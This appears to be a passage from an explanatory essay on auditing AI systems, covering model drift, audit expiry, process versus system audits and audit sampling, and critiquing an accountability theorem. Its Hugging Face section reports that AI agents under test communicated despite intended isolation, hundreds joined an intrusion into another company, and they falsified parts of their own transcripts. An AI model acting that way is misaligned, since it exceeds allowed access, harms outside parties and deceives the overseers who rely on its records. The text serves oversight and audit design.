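The date of an audit matters even when the model's name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying the founder's name and university but not the pitch. Facchini measured nine effects, including how much more the models invested in founders from elite universities such as Harvard and Oxford.

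Facchini sent identical prompts to the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026, making 5,400 calls each time. The advantage for elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for founders with French names disappeared. A joint test of all nine effects found a significant change (p = 0.005). But no single effect had changed significantly once Facchini allowed for the small number of founder names (36), and joint tests of this kind can exaggerate differences with so few names. Facchini also didn't record which model OpenAI actually served in the first round. The experiment therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the model behind the name had changed.

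The bias towards founders from elite universities appeared in all 16 runs on the main pitch, with models from five companies, but its form could change from one model to the next. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it funded them, gave them about 30,000 euros more. With its successor, the gaps were 33 points and 9,000 euros. An auditor who relied on the old result would have looked for the bias mainly in the amounts and missed most of it.

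Facchini suggests auditing a supplier's successive models as a class, because some properties persist from one model to the next. This would show the direction of the university bias, but it wouldn't give a regulator an up-to-date figure for its size or reveal a fault that only one version has.

### Annual audits and weekly updates

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and they can rely on the result for up to a year. Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028.

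A rented model can change or be withdrawn within a year. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later, and OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027. Suppliers' stated notice periods ranged from none to six months, but OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model when their policies stated six. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In October 2026, Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced this in a changelog, so a customer who didn't read it would have kept requesting the old model and received the new one without knowing.

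If a developer updates its system every week, the version that an annual audit examined is in use for one week and other versions are in use for the remaining 51. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of making the audit's main conclusion false, and nobody corrects it before the next audit. The chance that the conclusion is false after a year of updates is:

1 − 0.99^52 = 41%

Averaged over the year, the chance is about 22%. Auditing quarterly would reduce the average to 6% but require four times as many audits. These figures depend entirely on the invented 1%. A developer could estimate the real rate from how often its past updates failed their tests.

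Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors assess slow-moving matters such as management and safety culture periodically, review major changes when they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings and behaviour that change quickly. An annual audit is much better suited to assessing slow-moving matters than a system's current behaviour.

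### Auditing the system and auditing the process

A *system audit* tests a system in one particular state. A *process audit* examines how the organisation changes its system: who approves an update, which tests it must pass, what staff record about it, and how they would reverse it. A process audit stays useful for longer, because a company can keep the same procedure through 52 updates.

However, a company can follow a poor procedure perfectly. If the hypothetical recruitment vendor compared each update only with the previous version, a process auditor might find no breach of the rules even as the tool's accuracy steadily fell. A system audit against the original baseline would reveal the decline.

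A process audit also covers only the changes that the organisation controls. The purchasing company could correctly approve every edit to its instructions while its supplier pointed the same model name to a different model. Facchini similarly objects that proposals for continuous auditing inside companies assume that the organisation monitoring a system can also change it.

Under the financial auditing standard AS 2201, auditors can reuse an old test only if the company's controls over changes are effective. An auditor of an AI system could likewise test the system's current state, then test the controls over changes by submitting a deliberately faulty update in a test environment. If the update passes the company's checks, the procedure is inadequate, even if staff followed every step.

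Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. This avoids what they call abstraction errors, where an auditor examines one part and draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, a model may refuse dangerous requests in every test, but weak security could let someone steal it and remove its safeguards.

### Events that end an opinion

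According to Brundage and colleagues, audit findings should state the assumptions they depend on and expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For the purchasing agent, the auditor could use these conditions:

| Event | Effect on the opinion |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces, redirects or retires the model | Ends every finding that depends on the model |
| The company changes the instructions, tools, permissions or summariser | Ends the findings that the change could affect |
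| A new seller's agent connects, or a known one changes version | Ends findings about how the agents behave together |
| Test results or live requests move outside their stated limits | Suspends the opinion until someone finds the cause |
| A serious incident occurs | Suspends the opinion until the auditor has reviewed it |
| Someone discovers missing or altered records | Ends the findings that relied on them |
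| The opinion reaches its final date | Ends it, even if nobody has noticed a change |

The agent's memory changes with every order, so an opinion that ended with any change would expire after the first one. The auditor can instead write an opinion that covers a range of states, such as the tested memory plus up to 1,000 new records that have passed the company's checks. To do this, the auditor must test several states within the range, including one close to its limit.

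Software can enforce some of these conditions. After each change, it can compare the hashes of the instructions and tools with those in the audit report and mark the affected findings as expired. This doesn't work for a rented model, so Facchini wants suppliers to identify the version in every response and announce changes in advance.

### The order of the audit

1. *Scope.* The auditor and the company agree on the questions, the criteria, the period and the systems involved. The auditor should be able to extend the scope if the evidence leads elsewhere.
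2. *Access.* The auditor obtains the logs, saved states, test results and policies, and permission to interview staff. Some questions also require access to a model's internals or training data.
3. *State identification.* The auditor calculates the hashes independently and compares them with the identifiers in the decision records. If they don't match, the company may be presenting a different system from the one it uses.
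4. *Sampling of traces.* The auditor draws the sample, because the company might choose its best cases. A random sample of 300 orders has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of orders. The auditor should add a separate sample of risky orders.
5. *Independent tests.* The auditor runs new cases that the company hasn't seen, some of them outside the conditions the company usually tests.
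6. *Review of past changes.* For a system with 52 updates a year, software can check whether each one has a recorded test result, and the auditor can examine 15 in detail. If staff skipped a required review for five of the 52, the detailed sample has an 83% chance of including at least one of them.
7. *Evidence held by others.* The auditor asks the bank, the marketplace and the model's supplier for their records, and checks whether they agree with the company's.

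Access largely determines how confident the auditor can be. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels so that readers can tell a limited audit from a thorough one. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The proposal draws on experience in other industries, but several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from more auditing.

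### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

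This was an investigation of a past incident, not an audit against fixed criteria, but the investigators faced many of the same problems. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to answer, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and the company's planned remedies. The report therefore helps explain the attack but provides little evidence about whether OpenAI has prevented another one.

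The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned only two days, but OpenAI invited them back and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added a broader set. In total, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. They realised only on the third visit that a recurring word, which they had taken for a project phase, was an agent's name.

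The investigators also tested whether the records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. However, most transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity, so the dataset covered only a little over 90% of what the agents had done on the message board. The agents had also communicated elsewhere, and the investigators thought these other messages were a small minority but could not count them exactly.

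Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too long for three people to read. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits. These AI analysts produced over a thousand pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were examining. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators saw no specific case of an analyst lying, but were not confident they would have detected one.

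An auditor in this position could plant known violations in the transcripts and count how many the AI analysts find. Using another developer's model would also help, although the company might refuse to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor. The company could offer to run an open model on its own computers instead.

### Evidence outside the system's reach

The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious cases but couldn't rule out subtler ones. An auditor should therefore treat a trace as weak evidence if the audited system could have altered it.

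The purchasing company can reduce this risk by recording tool calls where they arrive, on a server the agent has no password for. The software that runs the model can also save the model's output before it reaches the agent's working environment. Sending hashes to an outside party, as suggested earlier for the lender, wouldn't help if the agent had supplied a false record.

The auditor can also check the agent's trace against other organisations' records. If the trace shows a search at 10:42 and the bank recorded a payment at that time, the trace is wrong or incomplete. The auditor should also take a sample of payments from the bank and look for the matching traces, because a sample drawn only from the traces would miss any payment the agent left out.

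The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports a case in which another party held evidence. Hugging Face did its own forensic analysis and counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. It contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Such records can show what a system did to somebody else, but they rarely show why, so an investigator still needs the developer's transcripts.

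### Who controls the terms

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had over 100. Its feedback also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI provided the computing credits. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they disclose in the report.

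Critics argued that an investigation on these terms was not truly independent. OpenAI had set the dates, agreed to only a narrow list of questions and kept the power to remove text. It could also choose not to invite the same investigators after the next incident, which gave them a reason to soften their criticism.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say these concerns affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

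The critics are right that the terms were restrictive, but that doesn't make the findings false. The report describes serious failures in OpenAI's testing and is unusually open about its own gaps. The statement about redactions gives readers some protection against missing text, but it doesn't cover questions that were never asked, which were probably the greater limitation.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms and wait for a period before moving between auditing and the AI industry. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Because companies have a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, boards and some regulators could receive the full report while the public reads a redacted one.

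METR had asked for much broader access before the report came out. According to The Decoder, METR wanted AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations into the causes of the worst incidents. The table compares METR's proposals with the access it obtained.

| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
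| Obtain complete transcripts or test environments | A little over 90% of the activity on the main message board |
| Interview staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Allow weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR also suggested retraining models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This could provide strong evidence of a cause, but it would be expensive, and only the developer could do it. METR accepts that a shorter investigation can be useful when the public needs basic facts quickly.

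### A claimed limit on accountability

After an audit or investigation, someone still has to decide who is responsible. Facchini would make the supplier responsible for the model and its name, and the company that uses it responsible for relying on a dated audit result. But Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that some groups of people and AI agents can't divide responsibility in a way that meets four basic conditions:

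- A member can be responsible only if their actions affected the outcome.
- A member's share of responsibility can't exceed the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome.
- At least one member must have more than a negligible share.
- The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies only to groups with a feedback loop that includes both people and AI agents, such as a diagnostic model that advises a doctor, who then gives the model new information. It also requires that the feedback settle over time, and that each AI agent's behaviour be a mixture of what a person would have it do and what it chooses independently.

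Tibebu and Shemtaga give each AI agent in such a loop an autonomy score between 0 and 1. They multiply the share of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve by the share of the information in its beliefs that the supervisor lacks. Let Λ be the lowest score and n the number of members in the smallest loop. The proof then has three steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so nobody else can be responsible for them.
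2. No member can predict such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, so no member can have a larger share than this.
3. The shares therefore add up to at most n × (1 − Λ), which is less than 1 if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n.

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. In the paper's trading example, Λ is 0.62, so the shares can still add up to 1. If the agents become more autonomous and Λ rises to 0.70, the shares add up to at most 0.90, and nobody is responsible for the remaining tenth. Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 artificial groups, which all behaved as the theorem predicts. They acknowledge that this checks the consistency of their model and provides no evidence about real organisations.

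The second step of the proof appears to be unjustified, because a member may know little about an agent's reasoning and still predict the outcome. If a trading group loses money on 95% of days, a trader who predicts a loss every day will be right 95% of the time without knowing how the agents choose trades. A lack of information about the agents therefore doesn't put a general limit of 1 − Λ on the accuracy of predictions.

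The second condition is also questionable, even without AI. Suppose an engineer working alone skips a safety check, knowing this has a 10% chance of causing an accident. If the accident happens, the condition limits the engineer's share of responsibility to 10%, and nobody is responsible for the other 90%. Most people would hold the engineer fully responsible for taking the risk. Unlikely outcomes cause the same problem in groups with little autonomy, although the paper claims groups below the threshold can always meet all four conditions. Its proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which isn't always true.

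The threshold is also odd in that it rises from 0.5 for a loop of two to 0.9 for a loop of ten, so responsibility becomes easier to divide as more members join. In practice, people often worry about the opposite, because it is harder to identify who is responsible when many have contributed. Shares of responsibility can also go to AI agents, so a group could meet all four conditions by assigning most of the responsibility to software that can't pay compensation.

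If we accept all the conditions and the limit on prediction, individual shares of responsibility can't always add up to 1, but that doesn't mean nobody can be accountable. Courts can already hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm they caused together. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that their impossibility result no longer holds if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, and they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions.

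They also argue that audits and transparency can't solve the problem while autonomy stays the same. But by their own definition, a transparency tool lowers an agent's autonomy score when it gives the supervisor more of the agent's information. An audit can also establish what happened without dividing up responsibility. The purchasing company and its suppliers can agree in advance by contract who will pay for each kind of failure, even if nobody could have predicted the specific failure.
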